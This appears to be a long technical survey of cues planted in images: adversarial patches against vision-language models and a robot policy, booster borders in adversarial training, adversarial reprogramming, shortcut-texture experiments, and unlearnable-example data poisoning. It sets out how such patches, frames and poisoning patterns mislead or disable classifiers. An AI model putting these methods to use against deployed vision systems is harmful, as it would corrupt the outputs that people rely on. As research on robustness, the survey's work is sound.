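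*Vision-language models* take a picture and a question and reply in words. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, asked five small ones to locate a person with a patch on the body. They counted only pictures in which the model could still locate the person behind a plain grey square, a control that the 2021 conflict test lacked. The patch caused failures in 9.2% of these pictures for MiniCPM-V 4.6, 20.1% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 57.7% for InternVL3-2B. The rates for six ordinary detectors ranged from 18.2% to 78.3%, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it was a vision-language model or a detector. The low rates may be partly due to the attack, which tried to stop the model from giving any location and may have had less to suppress in some models than in others.

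*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also separates the effect of a patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the picture. Masking parts of the picture left the model's answer with a similarity of about 0.92 to its original answer, where 1 means unchanged, while an optimised pattern lowered the similarity to about 0.55. Most of these patches were made for one picture, and a single patch for all pictures worked less well. The similarity scores don't translate directly into a rate of wrong answers, and the newest commercial models tested, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, are now old.

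*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for infrared images that lowered question-answering scores in four vision-language models. The models' answers stayed fluent but often named the wrong kind of subject.

The large-activation account may not carry over to a model as different as π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) identified a feature inside π0.5 that tracked the presence of a patch. Suppressing this feature when a detector signalled an attack raised task success only from 26.0% to 32.4%, compared with 54.4% when there was no patch. Much of the patch's effect presumably did not depend on this feature, though the researchers could suppress it only partly before the suppression itself did harm.

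More recent commercial models can also name the wrong object. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a picture of a dog with added noise as metal cutting tools. These examples were selected and used noise instead of a sticker, so they don't measure how often patches succeed.

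## A booster border shared by all classes

The helpful patches described earlier could reveal the label, because each class had its own. A designer can prevent this by putting the same cue on every image. Lee, Yu and Ro (2023) did this in *Advancing Adversarial Training by Injecting Booster Signal* with an optimised border, which they call a booster signal. The border surrounds the picture, so it hides nothing. For CIFAR-10 it is 5 pixels wide, which enlarges a 32-by-32 picture to 42 by 42, and the border makes up 42% of the result. Its main purpose is to help the classifier resist small hostile changes to the image.

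### Adversarial training

In the usual CIFAR-10 test of such resistance, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Ordinary classifiers have almost no defence against this. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a ResNet-18 classified 94.83% of normal pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

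*Adversarial training* is the standard remedy. The training program attacks each picture first and then trains the classifier on the attacked version. In the notation used earlier, it looks for the weights *w* that minimise

E[max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)], where no value in δ exceeds 8.

The program approximates the maximum by taking several small steps that raise the error and trimming any value that has moved too far. It then adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent. Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 44.94% of attacked pictures correctly, but its accuracy on normal pictures fell to 84.22%. Lee and colleagues wanted to improve both figures.

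### The four steps

In every pass through the training data, their program does the following:

1. It trains the classifier adversarially on pictures with a blank border.
2. It freezes the weights and adjusts the border to lower the error on normal pictures.
3. With the weights still frozen, it attacks the bordered pictures and adjusts the border to lower the error on the attacked versions.
4. It freezes the border and trains the classifier adversarially on bordered pictures.

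Pictures of all classes get the same border, so each adjustment has to lower the average error over many different objects. The attacks in steps 3 and 4 are computed with the border in place, as if the attacker knew about it.

Lee and colleagues explain the benefit through the *input gradient*, ∂*L*/∂*x*, which measures how much the error changes when a pixel changes slightly. If the gradient is small, a small attack can't do much. They found smaller gradients with the border than without it. A small gradient doesn't show that the classifier uses the object, because a classifier that ignored the picture completely would have a gradient of zero. The classifier's accuracy is the evidence that it doesn't ignore the picture.

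### How much the border helped

Lee and colleagues' hardest test was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety of attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that an attack has run long enough. The table gives accuracy for standard adversarial training and for the new method, with and without its border. WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet-18.

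| Network and test | Standard training | New method, border on | New method, border blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, normal | 85.59% | 86.69% | 85.06% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 47.93% | 52.32% | 47.00% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, normal | 83.81% | 84.89% | 83.02% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 46.02% | 47.25% | 46.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, normal | 55.45% | 56.68% | 55.01% |
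| ResNet-50, ImageNet, AutoAttack | 23.84% | 25.50% | 23.01% |

(The ImageNet classifiers used a faster form of adversarial training, and the limit on each colour value was 4 in training.)

The 4.4-point gain under AutoAttack on the WideResNet is the largest of its kind in the paper. The gain was 1 to 3 points with five other variants of adversarial training on the same network.

The 52.32% is also uncertain. A second table in the paper, which compares the border with other defences, gives 54.32% for what appears to be the same classifier. The other three figures in the row are identical in both tables, so one of the two is probably a typing error. The border ranks first at 54.32% but fourth at 52.32%, because three of the five rival defences score between 52.65% and 53.67%.

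The extra training time doesn't explain the gain. When Lee and colleagues trained the standard WideResNet for as long as the new method takes, it reached only 48.21% under AutoAttack. A border one pixel wide made almost no difference, and wider borders helped more.

### Whether the gain has held up

Published defences against such attacks often fail when other researchers test them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes one called Sabre, which failed after a single line of its code was corrected. Sabre's original evaluation had included no attack adapted to the defence and none that works without gradients. Lee and colleagues did better on both points, since they attacked the bordered pictures and used AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free method. That makes the gain fairly credible, but nobody seems to have re-tested it independently. A university record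 of the journal version, *Advancing Adversarial Training by Injecting Booster Signal* (2024), lists only three citations.

The closest related evidence comes from *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022), which optimised a shared border for a fixed, normally trained ResNet-18. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures rose from zero to about 17%, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 94.92% to 27.75%. A shared border evidently can't do much for a classifier that has no robustness of its own, so most of the robustness in Lee and colleagues' results must come from the adversarially trained weights, with the border adding a few points. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (2025) supports this, reporting that patterns optimised on a robust classifier inherit some of its robustness, though they generalise less well.

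Chen and colleagues then gave each class its own border. The class of a new picture is unknown, so their program tries all ten borders and picks the class whose border produces the highest confidence in that class. Accuracy on normal pictures was even lower, at 19.69%, because each border also raised confidence in its class on pictures of other classes. They added a penalty for cases where a wrong class's border produced the highest confidence, which raised accuracy to 40.01%. Two further penalties raised it to 57.57%, and accuracy under a ten-step attack was then 34.75%.

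When Xu and colleagues re-tested this class-by-class method with AutoAttack, it classified 0.61% of the attacked pictures correctly. They were promoting a rival method, and they had presumably trained quite different borders, since their version scored 92.67% on normal pictures. Even so, a robustness figure that comes from one group using one attack needs checking.

### Why a shared border can't reveal the label

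*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a border *B* and a label *Y*, it is

*I*(*B*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *B*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and *H*(*Y* | *B*) is what remains once the border is known. With ten equally common classes, *H*(*Y*) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Seeing a border that is on every picture leaves all 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. A sticker that always matches the class removes all 3.32 bits.

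In a finished classifier the weights are fixed, and here the border is fixed too. Two pictures can therefore get different predictions only because the pictures themselves differ. If the classifier ignored the picture, it would give the same answer every time and score 10% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues' WideResNet scored 86.69% with the border on, so it was using the picture. (The argument can't separate the object from its background, which is also part of the picture.)

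The border only works because all classes share it. In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues optimised a separate border for each picture, using its correct label. They couldn't do this for new pictures, whose labels are unknown. The separate borders could also have carried the label themselves, so high accuracy would have been little evidence that the classifier recognised the picture.

Lee and colleagues couldn't run a conflict test because all classes share the same border, so it can't indicate a class that disagrees with the object. They did test images with the border removed. Removing the object instead, by putting the border around a plain grey square, would show which classes the border makes the classifier more likely to predict, but they don't report trying this.

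### What the argument doesn't rule out

A border shared by all classes carries no information about the label, but it can still favour some classes over others. In the invented classifier used earlier, an object adds 4 points to the score of its own class. Suppose a border adds 3 points to "cat" on every picture. The classifier still labels a clear truck correctly, by 4 points to 3, but it labels a blurred truck worth only 2 points as a cat. If the border adds 9 points, the classifier labels every truck as a cat.

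In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018), Żołna, Zając and colleagues optimised a single four-pixel frame to cause errors when placed around any ImageNet picture. The frame covered less than 7% of the enlarged image, but it cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 0.1%. Accuracy was 72.34% with a black frame of the same width and 67.25% with a frame of random noise, so the presence of a frame does not by itself explain the drop. The classifier labelled most pictures with the optimised frame "maypole", perhaps because maypoles are colourful. When the researchers optimised the frame for a wrong class they had chosen, the classifier gave that class for 99.66% of pictures on average.

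Faint patterns spread over the whole picture have a similar effect. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found that a single pattern makes a classifier assign most pictures to a few "dominant labels". According to *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), such a pattern has strong features of its own, and the picture acts almost like noise in comparison. If that is also true of Żołna and colleagues' frame, the classifier nearly ignored the object.

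The booster border can't have a bias that strong, because 86.69% of predictions were right with it applied. A weaker bias is possible and would probably show most under attack, when nearly half the predictions were wrong. Lee and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether those errors were concentrated in a few classes.

The classifier can also depend on the border for its robustness. With the border blank, the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack dropped by 5.3 points, to slightly below that of standard adversarial training. Across all six training variants, the blank-border result was within one point of the result for standard adversarial training, so blanking the border removes roughly the gain it had provided. Step 1 probably limits the loss, since it keeps training the classifier on blank borders. A classifier trained only with the finished border could do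 much worse without it.

A forged border could be more dangerous than a missing one. Lee and colleagues' tests limit the attacker to small changes, but someone who controls the border could replace it entirely. Żołna and colleagues showed that a frame around an image can make an ordinary classifier mislabel it. It is not known how well an adversarially trained classifier would resist such an attack.

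### Borders that give a classifier a new task

A border can also change how a deep network uses the picture. The network combines picture and border pixels in nonlinear steps, so the border can change the effect of a given picture pixel. This can't happen in the simplest classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixels, because a fixed border only adds a constant to each score.

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used a shared border to make ImageNet classifiers count squares. They placed a small picture containing one to ten white squares in the middle of a large optimised frame, which was the same for every picture. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the numbers, so the right answer was "white shark" for three squares and "ostrich" for ten. With their weights unchanged, six networks counted correctly on between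 97.6% and 99.99% of pictures.

With other frames, the same networks classified handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 59% to 69%. Scrambling the digits' pixels beyond recognition hardly affected accuracy. Most networks with random weights did far worse, so the original training matters. Still, *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) calls it largely a mystery when and why the method works.

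In the counting task, the frame filled 98.6% of the input, but the answer still depended on the small picture in the middle. Żołna and colleagues' frame filled less than 7%, and the picture had almost no effect on the answer. The tasks differ, but what a border is optimised to do seems to matter much more than its size. Elsayed and colleagues' result also shows that a classifier can use the picture without doing its original job, since a network that answers "ostrich" when shown ten squares is responding to the squares.

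In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) applied the method to useful tasks and called it *visual prompting*. They added the same 30-pixel border over the edges of every picture in a dataset and kept the model fixed. Their main model was CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short written descriptions. Average accuracy over 12 datasets rose from 54.2% to 78.2%. Some of this gain came from using labelled pictures from each dataset, which CLIP on its own did not have. Training a new final layer on the same pictures gave 83.1%.

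The border helped most with images unfamiliar to CLIP. It raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.0% to 96.4%, but on pet breeds, which CLIP already classified well, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.0%. The method was much weaker on ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-50 averaged 25.7% accuracy with a border and 72.5% with a new final layer.

Bahng and colleagues suspected that the arbitrary pairing of new classes with old ones was partly responsible. To test this, they had a ResNet-50 separate cats from dogs. When "dog" stood for dogs and "cat" for cats, the network with its border got every picture right. When they swapped the labels, so that "cat" stood for dogs and "dog" for cats, and optimised a border for the swapped task, accuracy was only 62.5%, against 50% for guessing.

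## Textures planted in training images with a known reliability

Many cues match the object only most of the time, so they carry more information about the label than a border shared by every class but less than a sticker that always matches the object. Park and colleagues studied this range by adding textures to training images and controlling how often the texture matched the object. As with Salman and colleagues' squares of random noise, the cue is present during training, so training can adjust the classifier's weights to use it.

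### How much a texture reveals about the label

Each class has its own texture. When the program prepares a training image of class *y*, it adds that class's texture with probability *p*, and otherwise the texture of a different class picked at random. The probability *p* is the *cue reliability*. With *K* equally common classes, the mutual information between the label *Y* and the texture *T* is

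*I*(*Y*; *T*) = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)].

As in the formula for the border, the first term is the uncertainty before seeing the texture, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterward. For ten classes and *p* = 0.75, the sum is 3.32 − 0.31 − 1.29 = 1.72 bits. At *p* = 0.5 it is 0.74 bits, so a texture that is right half the time removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty. At *p* = 1 it is the full 3.32 bits. At *p* = 0.10 the texture is still in the image, but it matches the object no more often than it would by chance, so it carries no information about the class.

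### Classifiers fitted on frozen encoders

An *encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Park and colleagues froze six trained encoders, including ResNet-50, DINOv2 and a version of CLIP, and fitted only a final scoring layer on each, using the textured photographs. They also fitted a layer directly to the raw pixels. The table averages the results from all seven setups.

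| Reliability *p* | Information (bits) | Accuracy, texture as in training | Conflict accuracy | Cue-choice rate | Accuracy, texture removed | Texture's class chosen, object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% | 23.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.72 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
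| 1 | 3.32 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |
| 1, degraded images | 3.32 | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% | 98.1% |

On undegraded images, ordinary accuracy rises with *p* while conflict accuracy falls. Someone who chose among these five classifiers by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that does worst when the texture is wrong.

The first row is the baseline, where the texture predicted nothing in training. Conflict accuracy was 56.9%, so the nine wrong classes received 43.1% of answers, an average of 4.8% each. The texture's class received 4.9%, so the texture did not draw answers toward its class. It did make the images harder to classify, since accuracy was 9 points higher without it.

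Up to *p* = 0.75, a missing texture lowered accuracy only slightly. The classifier trained at that reliability scored 62.7% without the texture, 3.2 points below the one trained with an uninformative texture. But it still followed a wrong texture in 29.3% of conflict images, and testing only with missing textures would have revealed little of this problem.

At *p* = 1, the classifiers usually chose the texture's class, but on average the object still influenced their answers. In the conflict test, the object's class received 11.4% of the answers, while the eight classes that matched neither object nor texture received about 0.4% each. Accuracy without the texture was also well above the 10% expected by chance. Because these are averages, one or two of the seven classifiers may not have used the object at all.

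### The steep change near perfect reliability

Park and colleagues report that conflict accuracy falls by 0.187 per unit of *p*, a slope that fits the four conditions from *p* = 0.10 to 0.75. At *p* = 1, the same line would give an accuracy of about 41%, but the measured figure was 11.4%.

The information formula explains only part of this. The step from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.60 bits, nearly as much as all the earlier steps combined. But conflict accuracy fell by about 7 points per bit up to *p* = 0.75 and by about 21 points per bit after that.

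It helps to work out how an ideal observer would weigh the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the photograph looks like a cat and the texture is the one for trucks. Among trucks, that texture appears with probability *p*. Among cats, it appears with probability (1 − *p*)/9, because a wrong texture is equally likely to come from any of the nine other classes. The texture therefore favours "truck" over "cat" by a factor of

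9*p*/(1 − *p*).

This factor is 1 at *p* = 0.10, 9 at 0.5, 27 at 0.75, 171 at 0.95 and 891 at 0.99, and it has no limit at *p* = 1. At 0.75, the observer should still answer "cat" whenever the photograph favours "cat" by more than 27 to 1, as many clear photographs would. At *p* = 1, no photograph is clear enough to outweigh the texture. A trained scoring layer has finite weights, which may be why the classifier still chose some objects over the texture.

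On this account, the texture may predict the label better than the object does for images like those in training, so following it isn't necessarily a failure of learning. Following it becomes a mistake when the texture is less reliable in use than it was in training, and nothing in the training data indicates that this will happen.

The experiment has no condition between 0.75 and 1, where most deliberate cues would lie. If a factory puts on the wrong sticker once in a hundred times, for example, *p* = 0.99. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares ways of removing shortcuts from two-class medical classifiers, offers some indirect evidence about this range. With artificial cues, the methods differed clearly only at high correlations, and across the datasets they differed most at 98%. That would fit a steep rise in reliance on the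 cue close to perfect reliability, but a direct test would have to repeat Park and colleagues' experiment at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

### Fainter textures and poorer images

The results so far are for a texture overlay of strength 0.35. Park and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with weaker and stronger overlays. Each cell gives conflict accuracy, then the cue-choice rate.

| Overlay strength | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 1 |
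|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 70.4% / 3.3% | 62.1% / 18.9% | 28.2% / 60.3% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% / 4.3% | 51.7% / 24.9% | 15.8% / 78.6% |
| 0.35 | 56.9% / 4.9% | 44.9% / 29.3% | 11.4% / 85.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.0% / 5.6% | 38.3% / 34.3% | 7.8% / 90.3% |

Conflict accuracy fell as reliability rose at every texture strength. It was lower with the faintest texture at 100% reliability (28.2%) than with the strongest texture at 75% reliability (38.3%). Making a cue less conspicuous is therefore a weak safeguard if the cue always matches the class in training. Stronger textures also reduced accuracy, partly because they cluttered the image. At *p* = 0.10, where the texture doesn't predict the class, accuracy was 18 points lower with the strongest texture than with the faintest.

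Park and colleagues also tested whether training on degraded images could keep a classifier from relying on the texture, an idea they took from research on early blindness. A classifier that never sees fine detail might depend on it less. They degraded the training images but kept the texture perfectly reliable. On test images without the texture, accuracy was 12.9%, barely above chance, compared with 35.6% for the classifier trained on undegraded images. The degrading presumably destroyed more of the evidence about the object than about the texture. Some of the loss may also come from a mismatch between training and test images.

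The finding is a problem for boosting signals because people add them where images are poor. If a team trained a drone's vision model on foggy pictures that all contained a reliable landing-pad pattern, the model could learn the pattern but very little about the pad itself.

### Training the whole network

Park and colleagues next trained a small CNN and a ResNet-18 from scratch, in two stages. The texture had one of the reliabilities above in the first stage and was perfectly reliable in the second.

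| First-stage *p* | Conflict accuracy after first stage | Cue-choice rate | Conflict accuracy after one more epoch at *p* = 1 | Cue-choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

After 48 epochs of the second stage, every network had a conflict accuracy of zero and a cue-choice rate of 100%. Starting with an unreliable texture delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and one epoch undid most of the benefit. Park and colleagues conclude that the cue has to stay unreliable throughout any later training.

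The networks trained from scratch relied on the texture far more than the frozen encoders did, following it in 74.7% of conflicts at *p* = 0.75, compared with 29.3%. A frozen pretrained encoder already supplies features that describe objects, and training decides only how much weight the final layer gives them. That experiment therefore shows how a classifier weighs object features against the texture when both are available, but not how the encoder would have developed with the texture present. A network trained from scratch has to learn its own object features, and it may barely start if the texture reduces the error sooner.

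The networks trained from scratch were also poor at classifying objects. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but these two networks averaged 30.5% on conflict images even when the texture carried no information. By the ideal-observer argument, a classifier that finds only weak evidence about the object should often follow a texture that is 75% reliable. A better-trained network might keep following the object at higher texture reliabilities.

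The protection seems to last longer when the objects are easier to recognise. With handwritten digits, a small CNN that had started at *p* = 0.25 still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% after one epoch of biased training, compared with 1.7% for the CIFAR-10 networks. With four simple shapes and four textures, a small CNN had a conflict accuracy of 5.6% after ordinary training on a highly reliable texture and 81.2% after a schedule that began with random textures. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 89.4% and 87.7%. The tasks differ in several ways, so easier recognition is only the most likely explanation.

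The type of network also mattered, but the evidence conflicts on which type is less affected by the cue. When the digit texture was perfectly reliable from the start, the small CNN's conflict accuracy was 3.2%, while a small network built on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, reached 48.0%. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) found the opposite ranking. In its experiments, the planted cue's position in the picture depended on the class, and vision transformers lost more accuracy than CNNs did. Transformers may learn position cues more easily than texture cues, in which case neither design is safer in general.

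All of these textures are artificial, and the networks trained from scratch are small. The experiments also do not cover the common practice of adjusting all the weights of a large pretrained network on new images. Such a network would start with good object features but could lose them during this training.

### A single pixel, and digits joined to photographs

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested perfectly reliable cues in two earlier experiments, reported in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They made two altered versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, they added a single pixel near the left edge, and its position revealed the class. In the other, they gave each class of digit its own type of background texture.

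A ResNet made no errors on either training set. When the experimenters left out only the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the network had learned something about the digits, but very little for such an easy task. The cue was a single pixel, which makes this an extreme case of what Park and colleagues found with faint textures.

When the experimenters paired backgrounds and digits at random, the ResNet's error was 87.8%. Random pairing still gives about one digit in ten its usual background, so a network that used only the background would be wrong 90% of the time. If the ResNet classified all of those matching images correctly, its accuracy on the rest, where background and digit conflicted, was about 2%.

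Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a network that preserves all the information in the picture but uses only part of it for the class scores. Its errors were 57.1% without the pixel and 73.7% with shuffled backgrounds. They then trained a second classifier to read the digit from the part that the scores didn't use, and penalised the network whenever the second classifier succeeded. This pushed more information about the digit into the scores and cut the errors to 34.7% and 60.0%, which are still high for MNIST.

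Neither test shows directly whether the network ignored the digit while the cue was present. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, ran a direct test by keeping the cue and changing the object. They stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so the vehicles were easy to learn.

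Four large CNNs, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, reached 100% on the combined images. Replacing the photographs with randomly chosen ones hardly changed the distribution of the class scores, but shuffling the digits left the scores unrelated to the right answer. The networks had ignored the object content in this case. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the design to ten classes, and each digit always appears above the same class of photograph in training. It reports that a network relied mainly on the digits.

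Shah and colleagues also tested a cue that was sometimes wrong, using lists of 50 numbers instead of images. A single threshold on one number gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 could be used to identify the class every time, but this took six thresholds because the values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. Small networks reached about 95% accuracy, which fell to chance when the first number was shuffled. Networks trained without that number classified perfectly using the other 49.

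A network can follow a simple cue even when it is less reliable than the alternatives. This seems to conflict with the results from Park and colleagues' frozen encoders, where the classifier followed the object over a 75% reliable texture in most conflicts. The results probably differ because the encoders had already turned the photographs into usable features, whereas Shah and colleagues' networks had to work out the bands themselves. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training removed the preference for the simple cue.

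### Tests with larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Park and colleagues' texture experiment at a larger scale, but Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, ran a similar experiment on ImageNet. Their cue was JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. They defined 22 compression settings, assigned one to each of the 1,000 classes, and varied the share of training images that had their class's setting, giving the rest a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers from scratch for 300 epochs.

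This cue cannot fully replace the object, because its 22 settings carry at most 4.46 bits and identifying one of 1,000 classes takes 9.97 bits. Even if each class always appeared with the same setting, about 45 classes would share each setting, and the network would have to use the rest of the image to choose among them.

A weak link between compression and class did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but accuracy fell as the link became stronger. On test pictures compressed in the same way as the training pictures, accuracy rose. With a perfect link, the ResNet-50's internal representations of two sample classes were almost completely mixed together, and pictures were grouped by compression setting. These results broadly match those on CIFAR-10, but the main accuracy test used pictures without the planted link, so it is closer to removing the cue than to a conflict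 test.

A second version is relevant to the steep change near perfect reliability. Stojnić and colleagues linked every image in some classes and none in the others, rather than some images in every class. This seemed to make the network more sensitive to compression. A cue that is always right for half the classes may therefore be more harmful than one that is right half the time for all of them.

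They also trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey. This reduced the effect of compression on its accuracy from 2.7 points to 1.4, while overall accuracy dropped by less than a point. Degrading images seems to help when it harms the cue more than the object. Blur removes compression traces but leaves most objects recognisable, whereas Park and colleagues' degraded images still contained a readable texture.

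*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) covers 47 frozen encoders, including the largest models tested, with up to 1.1 billion weights. The experimenters labelled each test picture by finding the most similar pictures in a labelled collection. In one arrangement, pictures of the right class shared the test picture's compression setting, and in the other, pictures of all the wrong classes did. For some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between the two arrangements, although the objects in the pictures were the same.

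Training method mattered more than size. Models trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive, while those trained without labels or captions, including the largest of the 47 models, were the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect that the heavy blurring and colour changes used in training without labels explain the difference. When they added similar changes to the training of a CLIP-style model, the influence of compression and other processing dropped sharply. But some caption-trained models resist compression traces without such training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

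## Cues hidden in training data on purpose

Park and colleagues planted their textures to study shortcuts, but other people plant cues in training images for practical reasons. A photographer may want to publish pictures that are useless for training a classifier. An attacker may want a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a small mark appears. The cue can agree with the label in both cases, but its effect can differ greatly. A pattern too faint to see can keep a network from learning the objects if it is on every image, while a visible mark on a thousand correctly labelled images may have hardly any effect.

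### Patterns that make images useless for training

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, showed how the photographer could do this. Their method adds a pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the same limit as for the hostile changes in the booster-border tests. Like a helpful patch, the pattern lowers the classifier's error. A network in training can then get the right answer from the pattern, which leaves little error to adjust its weights towards recognising the object. The photographer can use one pattern for each class or a different pattern for each image.

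The experimenters tested the trained networks on clean images, which lack the added cue. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified about 95% of the test images correctly. When trained on marked images instead, it scored 16.4% with one pattern per class and 19.9% with a different pattern for each image, compared with 10% for guessing.

A pattern shared by a whole class is clearly a class-specific cue. Huang and colleagues saw no explicit link between the label and patterns that differ from image to image. In the case of these patterns, they thought training skips images whose error is already close to zero.

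In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that five kinds of added pattern are all almost *linearly separable*, meaning that one weighted sum of pixel values per class is enough to tell the classes apart. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who shortened feature vectors.) They subtracted each clean image from its marked version to isolate the pattern, then fitted a linear model to predict the label from the pattern alone. The model fitted 100% of the patterns from Huang and colleagues' method and at least 91.5% for each of the other four kinds. The same kind of model fitted only 49.9% of the clean photographs.

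This could have been a side effect of how people make such patterns, so Yu and colleagues tested the property on its own. They generated random patterns that cluster by class, without using a network or looking at the photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures with these patterns scored 13.5%. Generating the patterns for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds, versus about an hour for Huang and colleagues' method. Patterns that varied independently from pixel to pixel didn't work once training included random cropping and flipping, so the cue also has to survive any changes training makes to the pictures.

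In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) optimised patterns using only a linear model, and the patterns also worked on deep networks. Each table cell gives the accuracy on clean test images, first after training on clean images, then after training on marked ones.

| Network and dataset | Guessing | Huang and colleagues, one pattern per class | Yu and colleagues, synthetic patterns | Liu and colleagues, linear model |
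|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.0% / 16.4% | 94.7% / 13.5% | 92.1% / 12.8% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 95.1% / 14.7% | 95.0% / 10.6% | 93.5% / 17.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.5% / 4.0% | 74.8% / 9.0% | 72.7% / 2.1% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 1% | 76.5% / 2.7% | 79.7% / 11.0% | 66.0% / 2.3% |

Liu and colleagues also found that deep networks trained on marked pictures behave more like linear models, even when the patterns came from older methods. This makes sense because the extra layers add little if a weighted sum is enough for the training task.

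Linearly separable patterns work as cues, but so do some patterns that are not linearly separable. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive patterns, in which nearby pixel values follow a fixed rule. A linear model fitted only 39.6% of these patterns, compared with 53.9% of the clean photographs, yet the patterns still reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.8%. A two-layer CNN can tell these patterns apart, so the general requirement seems to be that the network can learn the pattern easily. *SoK* (2026), an overview, lists blurring and single altered pixels among the other cues that work.

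### Refitting the last layer

A network with low accuracy on clean images may still have learned useful object features in its inner layers that its final scoring layer doesn't use. To check, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze networks trained on marked images and fitted a new final layer on 5,000 clean ones. They did this using the network saved after each pass through the training data and reported the best result. A ResNet-18 with random weights reached 36.0% accuracy this way, which is the baseline for the third column below.

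| Pattern in the training images | Accuracy on clean images | Best accuracy with a new final layer | Accuracy after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, one per class | 14.5% | 34.1% | 90.0% |
| Error-minimising, one per image | 24.6% | 39.6% | 65.2% |
| Random noise, one per class | 10.0% | 66.8% | 90.4% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 58.7% | 13.0% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 70.0% | 14.7% |

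For six of the eleven kinds of marked data tested, networks trained on the data beat the untrained network by more than 10 points. So "unlearnable" is often the wrong word, and an owner who worries about privacy can't treat low test accuracy as proof of protection.

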